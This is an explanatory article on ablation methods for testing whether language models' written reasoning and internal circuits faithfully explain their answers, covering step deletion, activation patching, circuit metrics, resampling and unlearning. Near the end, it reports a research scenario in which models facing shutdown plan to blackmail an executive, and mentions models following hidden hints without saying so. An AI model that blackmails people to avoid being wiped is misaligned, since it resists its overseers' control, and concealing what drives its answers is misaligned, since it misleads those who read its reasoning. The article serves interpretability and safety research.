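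The problem is clearest for o4-mini. On the reviews, which have only two possible answers, its sufficiency rate was 1.6 per cent, whereas random guessing would give about 50. Many of its replies may have been blank, blocked or unreadable, and the program may have counted them as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty kept o4-mini's reviews out of a separate test of whether models agree with wrong answers, to avoid a content filter. If the filter blocked replies in the deletion test, it may explain some of the model's high necessity rate.

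Basu and Chakraborty found one such error in their own program for reading answers about news topics. The program looked for the word "world" first, so it misread phrases such as "real-world implications" and assigned 475 of Claude's 497 answers to world news. Claude's accuracy appeared to be 27 per cent and its necessity rate 73 per cent. After they corrected the program, Claude's accuracy was 86 per cent and its necessity rate 3.5 per cent.

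A simple check is to give the model back its complete reasoning and see whether its answer changes. If the answer still changes often, the deletions are not the cause. o4-mini's answers often change when a step is deleted, but until someone runs this check on it, that is weak evidence that the model depends on its steps.

The taxonomy in the first version makes this mistake easier to make. It labels a model's reasoning "random guess" when necessity and sufficiency are both low. But guessing among four options gives high necessity and low sufficiency, which the taxonomy labels "context dependent" and counts as a sign of genuine step-by-step reasoning.

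### The probability that a step is necessary

Counting changed answers treats a change from right to wrong the same as a change from one wrong answer to another. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, look only at whether the answer is correct. They adapt three definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- The **probability of sufficiency** belongs to a whole chain of thought. Among cases where the model answered wrongly with other reasoning or none, it is the chance that this chain would have led to the correct answer.
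- The **probability of necessity** belongs to a single step. Among cases where the model answered correctly with the chain, it is the chance that it would have answered wrongly if that step had been different.
- The **probability of necessity and sufficiency**, or PNS, is the chance that the model answers correctly with the original chain *and* wrongly with the altered one.

Suppose a model answers correctly in 90 of 100 runs with the original chain, and in 60 of 100 with one step altered. We can't observe the same run both ways, so we don't know how the 60 and the 90 overlap. Yu and colleagues first assume *monotonicity*, which means that replacing a step with an incorrect one never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Every run that succeeds with the altered chain would then also have succeeded with the original, and we can subtract:

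PNS = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

In 30 of the 100 runs, the model succeeds only with the original step. The step's probability of necessity is 30/90, or 0.33, because 30 of the 90 runs that succeed with the original chain would have failed with the altered one. Its probability of sufficiency is 30/40, or 0.75, because the original step would have corrected 30 of the 40 runs that fail with the altered chain. These figures assume monotonicity, meaning that the original step never turns a success into a failure. Without that assumption, we can say only that the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) lies between 0.30 and 0.40.

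If the original chain always leads to the correct answer, the assumption is unnecessary. The PNS is then the share of altered-chain runs that fail.

Yu and colleagues use a counterfactual test to shorten a model's reasoning. They start with a chain of reasoning that reaches the correct answer and replace each step in turn rather than deleting it. A model writes an alternative step and continues from there, without repeating what the original step said. Another model then scores the new chains. If the new chains score well on average, Yu and colleagues drop the original step as unnecessary.

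One version of the pruning method cut Qwen-2.5-72B's reasoning on grade-school maths from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90 to 97 per cent. On competition maths, the same version cut the reasoning only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. But in another setup, pruning cut DeepSeek-R1's much longer reasoning on competition problems from 157.8 steps to 68.3.

The gains in accuracy are less impressive than they look because the method requires the correct answer in advance. Better evidence comes from using the pruned reasoning to teach models. Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, on 1,229 chains. Training on the pruned chains raised its accuracy on a set of mid-level maths problems from 85.8 to 86.7 per cent, while training on the same chains unpruned lowered it to 59.8 per cent. But pruning didn't always help. With pruned examples placed before the same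 problems, Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 81.2 per cent.

These results show that the remaining steps are often enough to reach the answer, but not that the model made no use of the removed steps when it first solved the problem. Similarly, a mathematician may need several failed attempts to find a proof, then leave them out of the published version.

The scoring also combines whether the new chain is coherent and logical with whether its answer is correct. A removal test should keep these questions separate, because otherwise a step can count as necessary when the argument is worse without it, even if the model still gets the right answer. Such a result is evidence that the step supports the answer, but not that it caused the model to give that answer.

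### Where in the reasoning a step matters most

A step's position may affect how much it matters. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested three models on grade-school maths, bracket matching and logic puzzles about invented creatures. They put an error into one step, cut off everything after it, and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer.

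A language model gives every possible next word a score. Ye and colleagues take the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of its best rival, adjusted so that they can compare different models. Their measure is the percentage of this gap that disappears:

(gap before − gap after) / |gap before| × 100

If the gap falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75. A result of 0 means the error made no difference, and a negative result means it made the model more confident in the correct answer. This measure detects effects too small to change the answer, as recording the strength of support did for the tea argument.

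Ye and colleagues report that a step's influence peaks 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the reasoning, and that later steps contribute little or even do harm. They suggest that developers could cut the rest. But their own results vary much more than this. The table shows the step with the most influence, and how far through the reasoning it comes:

| Task | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
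| Maths (8 steps) | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
| Brackets (12 steps) | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| Logic (16 steps) | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine peaks fall between 70 and 85 per cent. For Llama and DeepSeek on the logic puzzles, the last step matters most, so no later steps can be cut.

Even these peaks are hard to interpret, because putting an error in one step also removes every later step. An error in step 3 of 16, for example, removes steps 4 to 16. The step with the error is also always the last thing the model reads before it answers, which may give it more influence than it would have in the full text. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that when an error has little effect, the model may not rely on that step, or the earlier steps may already have been enough. They suggest replacing the step and keeping the rest.

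Ye and colleagues' strangest result is for Gemma on the logic puzzles. Gemma answered 99 per cent of them correctly, but its average score was −52.5, so errors in its reasoning made it considerably more confident in the correct answer. They take this to mean that Gemma had already worked out the answer and that its written reasoning only interfered. But a step that had no effect would score about 0, so Gemma's confidence clearly depended on its reasoning, though not in the way a reader would expect from it.

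The errors may be partly responsible. In the paper's example, "Every wumpus is a zumpus" becomes "No wumpus is a zumpus". If the correct answer to a puzzle is "False", adding the word "No" might make a model more likely to give that answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama and DeepSeek had positive scores on the same task. The tester could check for this effect by scoring puzzles whose answer is "True" separately from those whose answer is "False".

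## Removing input words or internal parts of a neural network

Many models answer without writing any reasoning. A model that sorts film reviews, for example, may return only "positive" or "negative". Explanations of such answers usually point to certain input words or parts of the network, and a tester can remove either.

### Deleting the cited words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put together seven datasets in which people have marked the text that supports the right answer. They also proposed two scores for explanations that cite words from the input. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its original answer after reading the input *x*, and let *r* be the cited words. Then:

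comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the tester deletes the cited words, so a high score means that they mattered. Sufficiency is the fall in probability when the tester keeps only the cited words, so a low score means that they were sufficient.

Suppose a model rates two reviews as positive, and the explanation cites the word "superb" both times:

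| Review | Full text | Without "superb" | Only "superb" | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| "Superb acting and a wonderful script" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In the first review, "superb" was necessary for a positive rating. The sufficiency score is negative because the model is more confident without the complaint about the plot. In the second, "superb" alone was enough for a positive rating, but so was the rest of the review without it. A tester who looked only at comprehensiveness would dismiss a word that may well have influenced the model.

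Some methods score every word for importance instead of citing a few. To test these methods, DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averaged the results. They compared attention, *gradients* and *LIME* on film reviews. Gradients score a word by how much a tiny change to it would shift the output, while LIME reruns the model on many altered versions of the text.

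| Method | Agreement with people's highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention selected the words people would have picked, but deleting LIME's words lowered the model's confidence more, so the most plausible explanations were not the most faithful ones. LIME has an advantage in this test because it also works by altering the text and rerunning the model. Deleting random words (bottom row) lowered the model's confidence by nearly half as much as deleting the words attention selected, perhaps partly because text with missing words is unlike the text the model was trained on.

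### Three ways to ablate a component

A tester can't simply delete a part of a network, because later parts use its output in their own calculations. Something has to go in its place. Suppose a component outputs 9 after a singular subject and 11 after a plural one. A later component subtracts 10, which gives −1 or +1, and the model then chooses "is" or "are" accordingly. There are three common replacements:

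- **Zero ablation** sets the output to 0. The later component now computes −10, which never happens in normal use.
- **Mean ablation** uses the average over a set of inputs. If half of them are singular, the average is 10, and the later component computes 0, which favors neither verb.
- **Resample ablation** uses the output from another input. If the tester borrows 11 from a plural sentence, the later component computes +1, as though the subject were plural.

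Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies between inputs, which here is whether the subject is singular or plural. Zero ablation also removes what stays the same, such as the baseline of about 10 that the later component relies on. Mueller considers zero ablation generally unprincipled, except for components that are normally at 0.

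### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second input, usually one that differs as little as possible from the first but reverses the right answer. Take Mueller's pair again, "The manager" and "The managers", and let *y* be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". With invented numbers, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on "The manager". It prefers "is", with *y* = −4.
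2. Run it on "The managers", where *y* = +4, and save the activation of one component.
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite that component's activation with the saved one. Let the rest of the network compute as usual. Now *y* = −1.
4. Subtract the first result from the third.

indirect effect = *y*(patched) − *y*(original) = −1 − (−4) = 3

This is called the *indirect* effect because it measures how much changing the input affects the output through this component. Changing the whole input moves *y* by 8, so this component accounts for a good part of the change. But the model still ranks "is" higher, so the component's original value was not necessary for that answer.

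A tester can patch in either direction. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the two directions as *noising* and *denoising*:

- **Noising** puts a value from "The managers" into the run on "The manager", as above. Every other component starts with the information for a singular subject. If the model switches to "are", that information was not enough without this component, so the component was necessary.
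- **Denoising** puts a value from "The manager" into the run on "The managers". Every other component starts with the information for a plural subject. If the model switches to "is", this one value was sufficient to produce the answer.

Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose the model chooses "is" only when two components both signal a singular subject. Noising either one makes the model switch to "are", so both are necessary. Denoising only one doesn't bring "is" back, so neither is sufficient. If either signal were enough for "is", denoising one component would bring "is" back, but noising one would change nothing, so a tester who only noised components one at a time would miss both.

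Denoising shows that a component is sufficient only in a narrow sense, because the run on "The managers" still supplies everything the two inputs have in common, including the information that a verb should come next. The test shows that the component can determine which verb the model chooses, but not that it could produce a verb by itself.

### Ablation as a check on written reasoning

Researchers have also used ablation to test a chain of thought. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions both directly and after reasoning in writing. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, an extra network that breaks activations down into *features*, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. They found the features that were active at the answer in both cases, removed them from the direct run and measured how far the answer's probability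 fell.

It often fell a lot, especially when they removed features from the middle-to-late layers. Removing an equal number of features that were active only in the direct run made almost no difference. The researchers treat a large fall as evidence that the written reasoning is faithful.

The result is weaker evidence than that, because the experiment used only questions to which the model gave the same answer in both runs. If the model is about to answer "B" in both, some of the shared features may represent "B". Removing them would make "B" less likely even if the written reasoning had no effect on the answer.

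### Circuits as explanations

A *circuit* is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out a particular task. Each component is one step of the explanation.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, predicts the last word of sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", and the model prefers the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. The researchers traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 *attention heads*, components that move information from one place in the text to another. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

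To run the circuit without the rest, they mean-ablated every other attention head. They took the averages from sentences with three different names, which have the same grammar but no repeated name. Let *F* be the average score of the right name minus that of the wrong one. For the whole model *M*, *F* was 3.56. They set three tests for the circuit *C*:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit should do about as well as the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
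- **Completeness.** If we remove any set of heads *K* from both the circuit and the model, they should still do about equally well. So |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every *K* in the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Every head *v* should matter in some situation. For each one, there should be a set *K* such that removing *v* as well as *K* gives a clearly different score from removing *K* alone.

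Wang and colleagues explain completeness with a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. A proposed circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. If we remove that one from both the proposed circuit and the full model, the proposed circuit is empty, but the model can still do the task with the other copy. The minimality test handles the same problem by removing a set of components *K* before removing the component *v*, so that copies of *v* can't hide its effect.

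The circuit did fairly well on the first test. The gap was 0.46, so it kept 87 per cent of the model's score. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the score by only about 1 per cent of the model's total. The circuit did worse on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, revealed only small differences, but when the researchers searched for the set with the largest difference, they found a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the model's score.

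They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads, which take over when the main ones fail, or the heads that make the right name less likely. Its gap was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. A high faithfulness score is therefore poor evidence that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

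The 26 heads also cannot do the task on their own. The researchers had left all of the network's *MLP blocks*, its other main type of component, in place. When they ablated all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### The score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with small changes to the method. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. One version gave a typical score well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating heads at every word, rather than leaving them intact at the words where the circuit includes them, also lowered the scores.

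The circuit's results also varied widely between sentences. For some, its score was far higher than the model's, and for others it scored the wrong name above the right one. These high and low scores partly cancelled out, so the circuit matched the model much better on average than on individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues argue that no single kind of ablation is the right one. They use a tiny network whose workings they knew in full, because a program had written its weights directly, without training. At each position in a text, the network computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". This requires the position of each character, which one connection carries.

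Resample ablation of that connection has no effect, because the third character is in third place in every input. Zero ablation removes this positional information, and the network fails. So the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Both results are correct, because zero ablation identifies what the network needs to do the task at all, while resample ablation identifies what it needs to tell one input from another. Similarly, mean ablation preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so the indirect-object circuit only has to account for which name.

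### Circuit evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually compare a circuit with a fully ablated model as well as with the intact one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula, where *m* is the average score and ∅ is the model with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

If the model scores 4, the circuit scores 3 and the fully ablated model scores 1, the faithfulness is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 2/3. Dividing 3 by 4 would give 0.75, but this would credit the circuit with the point that the model scores even when fully ablated.

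This formula tests sufficiency, and a separate test covers necessity. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls the necessity measure *kill*. It reaches 1 when ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating all the components under study. Components can score high on sufficiency but low on necessity. In a zero-ablation check in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a Llama model that kept only a comparison set of "near-zero" attention heads retained about 70 per cent of its accuracy, yet removing those heads lowered its accuracy by less than 6 per cent.

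Better scores have not settled which ablation to use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained models with most of their connections set to zero, to make the circuits easier to read. It checked the circuits with mean ablation because activation patching gave good scores too easily, often to circuits that explained little. Miller and colleagues found the reverse for GPT-2, where the resampled values gave lower scores. Even the weight-sparse circuits didn't fully pass *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies it should make no difference.

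A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while failing to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared each circuit's choice of name with the model's on the indirect-object task. Under mean ablation, four circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. The original circuit of 26 heads had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the errors.

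An average score barely reflects this failure because errors are rare. In one test set, the model made 225 mistakes in 26,000 sentences. A hypothetical circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1 per cent of the time and explain none of its mistakes. The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close calls. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise only because many errors may be close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse.

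They then searched for heads that the original circuit had left out. Restoring some of these at particular positions in the sentence raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on new sentences, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit explains fairly well how the model gets the name right, but an explanation of why it sometimes says "John" has to include the missing heads.

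A circuit can pass a necessity test without being specific to one task. A computer needs its power supply to do arithmetic, but the power supply doesn't explain how the computer does it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, then ablated each circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. With their main method for finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

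Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific, with a difference of 29.4 points, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only 3.9 per cent of an example's circuit, compared with 88.6 per cent for the larger components. *Slaying the Hydra* accounts for specificity by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task.

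The circuit found also depends on the discovery method. Li and Subramani's two methods produced circuits for the same task that overlapped by 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical). The main method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

Two circuits for the same task can differ without either being wrong. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 sequence-copying circuits from five small models, using words that ranged from rare to common in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but a circuit found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa, so the differences may not mean that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of the full circuits' performance.

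The same study found that a circuit's accuracy can rise by up to 85 percentage points if researchers keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections in the circuit. This makes the circuit look much better than it is, because they are testing a much larger explanation than the one they proposed.

### When dependence does not carry through

A network's output can depend on *B*, and *B* on *A*, without the output depending on *A*. This is easy to miss when following a chain of arrows in a circuit diagram. Mueller illustrates the point with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He would not have ducked without the boulder, and he would not have survived without ducking. But he would have been safe if there had been no boulder, so the boulder didn't save his life.

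If a man ducks to avoid a boulder, removing his ducking leaves the boulder rolling towards him, while removing the boulder removes both the ducking and the danger. A component of a network can likewise have two effects that cancel out. Suppose component *A* raises *B* by 5, which raises the output by 5, but *A* also lowers the output by 5 through another route. Ablating *B* lowers the output by 5, but ablating *A* leaves it unchanged.

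The chain holds when *A* can produce every value that *B* might take and all of *A*'s influence on the output passes through *B*. Mueller thinks this is rare in neural networks, because a layer usually has many parallel routes. All of a layer's results together form a bottleneck that this influence must pass through, but they are too complicated to interpret as a single step.

So we can't infer from a chain of arrows that the first component affects the output. But if researchers keep only the components that change the output when ablated, they may throw away the ones that explain how an important component works.

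Mueller found this in a circuit that he and other researchers had published earlier for Pythia 70M, a small open model. Given a list with items numbered 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts "4". The circuit contained a *succession* feature in layer 3, which promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led to it.

Mueller reran the same discovery method with one change. Instead of looking for features that affect the model's prediction, he looked for features that affect the succession feature. The new circuit shows how the model builds it up (layers count from 0):

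1. In layer 0, some features detect particular numbers.
2. In layer 1, others detect sequences of numbers in any order.
3. In layer 2, others detect sequences of *increasing* numbers.
4. These feed into the succession feature in layer 3.

A parallel chain of features detects first any comma, then commas in lists of numbers, and finally comma-separated number lists. The original circuit left out features and connections in these chains. Without them, a reader could see that the model continues sequences, but not how it recognizes a sequence or that this feature responds mainly to numbers.

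Keeping every such component would make the circuit unreadable. Mueller's method also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, probably because the test texts happened to contain many citations. He recommends keeping at least some components that affect only other components, and using more varied texts to find them. He then recommends testing the circuit on texts that differ in controlled ways from those used to find it.

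## Choosing the unit, the replacement, the score and the controls

The same circuit in GPT-2 got different scores under different kinds of ablation, and tests of written reasoning depend just as much on the tester's choices. Whether a step appears to matter can depend on any of four choices: how much to remove at a time, what to put in its place, how to measure the change in the answer, and what to compare that change with.

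### How much to remove at a time

Tests of written reasoning usually remove one sentence at a time. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) defend this choice in *Thought Anchors*, arguing that sentences are more coherent than single words and less likely than paragraphs to mix several steps. But sentence boundaries are partly a matter of style. Claude solved the problem about Janet's ducks in two sentences, and deleting either one left its answer at $18. If it had written "16 − 3 − 4 = 9, and 9 × $2 = $18" in one sentence, deleting that sentence would have removed both calculations and left only the question.

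A sentence can also be too small a unit. Bogdan and colleagues studied a DeepSeek model's long solution, in which it worked out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model converts the number to decimal, getting 419,430 in sentence 32, and later checks the conversion and confirms the figure in sentence 59. If we delete only sentence 32, the model can probably still find the figure in the check. To learn whether the conversion mattered, we would have to remove both the calculation and the check.

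Many sentences can also each have a small influence on the conclusion. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each they found reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then showed the model the question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on. The model finished the reasoning 100 times from each point.

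The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually from one sentence to the next. A tester who removed one sentence at a time might therefore find that no single sentence mattered much, even though together they had changed the answer.

Removing a larger block avoids this problem but doesn't show which part of the block mattered. There are also too many possible blocks to test them all. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, and a text of that length contains 10,440 runs of consecutive sentences. One compromise is to divide the reasoning into stages, such as planning, calculating and checking, and remove one stage at a time. The tester can then test single sentences within the stages that matter.

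### Keeping or rewriting the later steps

After removing a sentence, the tester can keep the sentences that follow or have the model rewrite them. The kept sentences may already contain the result of the missing step, as the second line of Claude's solution contained $18. If the model rewrites them, the test captures everything the removed sentence led to, but the model may write the missing step again.

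In truncation, one of Lanham and colleagues' tests, the model must answer immediately, without writing the later steps. Bogdan and colleagues compared this method with rewriting, using 20 solutions to ten hard maths problems. Calculations seemed to matter most when the model had to answer immediately, but plans and expressions of doubt such as "Wait" mattered more when it was allowed to continue.

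The base-16 problem shows why. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model starts towards the answer 5 × 4 = 20. But the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary, only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. Sentence 13 is a plan to convert the number to decimal. Runs continued from just after this sentence are correct much more often than runs continued from just before it. If the tester demands an answer immediately after sentence 13, the plan looks useless because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

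An immediate answer shows what the model can conclude from the text so far. To test whether a plan led to the answer, the tester has to let the model carry out the plan before it answers.

### Wrong values and resampled sentences

The tester can also replace the sentence instead of leaving a gap. One option is to use a wrong value, such as "7 eggs remaining" instead of 9. This gives the model false information, so it is more like denying a premise than deleting it.

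Another option is to let the model write a different sentence. Bogdan and colleagues do this by *resampling*:

1. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, and let the model finish 100 times.
2. Keep only the text before the sentence, and let the model write a new sentence and finish, again 100 times.
3. Discard the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. Compare the answers from the two sets of runs.

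This closely follows Lewis's rule for counterfactuals. The weak point is line 3. Bogdan and colleagues compare sentences using software that turns each one into a list of numbers. It may treat "9 eggs remain" and "7 eggs remain" as nearly the same, although the difference determines the answer.

Macar and colleagues show how much the replacement can matter. In their scenario, an AI system at a fictional company reads in the company's emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models plan to blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences they wrote themselves, or took from another model or another context, barely changed how often the models blackmailed him. Suitable sentences picked from those the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some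 cases stopped the blackmail completely.

A tester who used only handwritten sentences would have concluded that expressing doubt makes no difference. Macar and colleagues think the model ignores inserted sentences because they often fit badly into the surrounding text. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5 per cent of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text around them, compared with 11.4 per cent of the resampled ones. But the resampled sentences may also contain more information, since a doubt that the model writes itself might mention a specific alternative, such as writing to the chief executive. The researchers would have to compare sentences with the same content to find out how much of the effect comes from a better fit.

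### Erasing the knowledge behind a step

Deleting a fact from the written reasoning doesn't remove it from the model's weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to erase it from the weights. They train the model to make one reasoning step less probable, targeting only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers. Then they ask the question again and have the model answer without reasoning. They repeat this for each step, starting from the original model each time. If erasing at least one step changes the answer, they count the reasoning as faithful.

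They compared this with Lanham and colleagues' method of inserting a mistake into the text. The table shows how often each method changed the answer.

| Model | Questions | Erasing a step | Inserting a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | School science | 40% | 16% |
| Phi-3 | School science | 39% | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B | General knowledge (yes or no) | 31% | 32% |
| Phi-3 | General knowledge (yes or no) | 22% | 50% |

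On the general knowledge questions, Llama's reasoning looks more faithful than Phi-3's if we erase steps, and less faithful if we insert mistakes.

Inserting a mistake tests whether the model uses what it reads, while erasing a step tests whether its answer depends on the knowledge that the step expresses, even if the model never reads the step. Tutek and colleagues call these properties *contextual* and *parametric* faithfulness. A model that knows a fact well may ignore the sentence stating it and still depend on the fact, so its reasoning can be faithful only in the parametric sense.

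Erasing one fact may damage others. To check for this, Tutek and colleagues gave each altered model 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, the models kept between 95 and 99.5 per cent of their answers, and their scores on a general exam hardly changed. But small side effects add up when any one step can make the reasoning count as faithful. On the science questions, Llama-3-8B kept 98.3 per cent of its other answers. Suppose its reasoning has five steps, and each erasure has an independent 1.7 per cent chance of changing the answer by accident. The chance of at least one accident is then

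1 − 0.983⁵ = 0.08

So about 8 per cent of the model's reasoning could count as faithful by accident. This is well below the 40 per cent that Tutek and colleagues found, but too large to ignore.

They also report that the answers changed more often when they erased the steps more thoroughly, and take this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful. General damage to the model would produce the same pattern, so the check on other questions is better evidence.

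### Inputs unlike anything in training

When a step is removed, a model trained on complete texts may change its answer because the text now has a gap, rather than because the step's information is missing. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, raise this problem for tests that cut reasoning short, because the cut can leave an incomplete or meaningless sentence. They cite Sara Hooker and colleagues, who had made the same objection to testing image classifiers by blanking out pixels.

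Hooker and colleagues' remedy was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They blank out the pixels that an explanation ranks as most important, train a new model on the altered images and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, their unfamiliarity no longer lowers its accuracy. But it is a different model, and may have learned to rely on parts of the image that the original did not use. Peter Hase and colleagues (2021) proposed training the model on inputs with parts removed from the beginning, so that testers can examine the same model that people will use. This requires control over the training.

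Resampling needs no retraining, because the model writes the replacement itself and the text remains natural. Bogdan and colleagues also tried leaving a sentence in the text but blocking the model's attention to it. They accept that this puts the model in an unfamiliar state, so they compared the results with those from resampling. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this good agreement for two noisy methods that measure partly different things, but it is too weak to justify using one method in place of the other.

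### Edits with a predicted result

The tester can also choose an edit that implies a particular new answer. If we change "9 eggs remaining" to "7 eggs remaining" and have the model continue, a model that uses the number should answer $14. There are then three possible results:

- **$14.** The model used the edited number.
- **$18.** It ignored the edit or corrected it.
- **Anything else.** The edit disturbed the model, but we can't tell whether it used the number.

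A model disrupted by a strange input might give any wrong answer, but it would rarely give $14 by chance. So this test distinguishes a model that uses the step from one that is only disrupted by the change to it. Counting changed answers can't separate these two cases.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to tasks in which the written steps fully determine the answer. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking a list of statements true or false, and each true statement earns a fixed number of points. If the tester changes one mark, only one total is correct. In another task, the model predicts a short program's output by writing down the value of each variable as the program runs.

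The study tested 12 models on four such tasks. It first checked whether each model's answer followed from its own steps, then edited the steps and checked whether the new answer followed from the edited ones.

| Model | Task | Fits its own steps | Fits the edited steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Grading | 85% | 86% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Grading | 70% | 77% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Program output | 60% | 47% | 43% |
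| Qwen3-235B | Program output | 74% | 17% | 16% |

On the program task, Qwen3-235B's answers agreed with its own steps most often, so a test of agreement alone would have ranked it first, but it followed the edited steps least often of all the models. The program is still in the prompt, so a capable model can work out the output without the written steps. When grading, a model needs the edited marks to get the new total, and the larger models did much better on that task.

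A model may ignore an edit because it has noticed a mistake. If that were the main reason, we would expect models to accept edits that correct their steps more readily than edits that spoil them, but Somov and colleagues generally found the opposite. This isn't conclusive, because they could only correct steps that the model had got wrong, which probably came from harder problems. Telling the models to trust the edited steps over everything else didn't reliably help. It raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B passed both checks from 52 to 63 per cent on grading, but lowered it from 31 to 21 per cent on fact-checking.

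The failures nearly disappeared when the model passed its steps to an external program that computed the answer. In most cases, fewer than 3 per cent of answers then agreed with the original steps but failed to follow the edit. Somov and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly struggled with the calculation, although they say that on the program task the larger models had bypassed the written steps. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because with the external program the model only has to copy the edited steps, so it needs no arithmetic and can't substitute its own answer.

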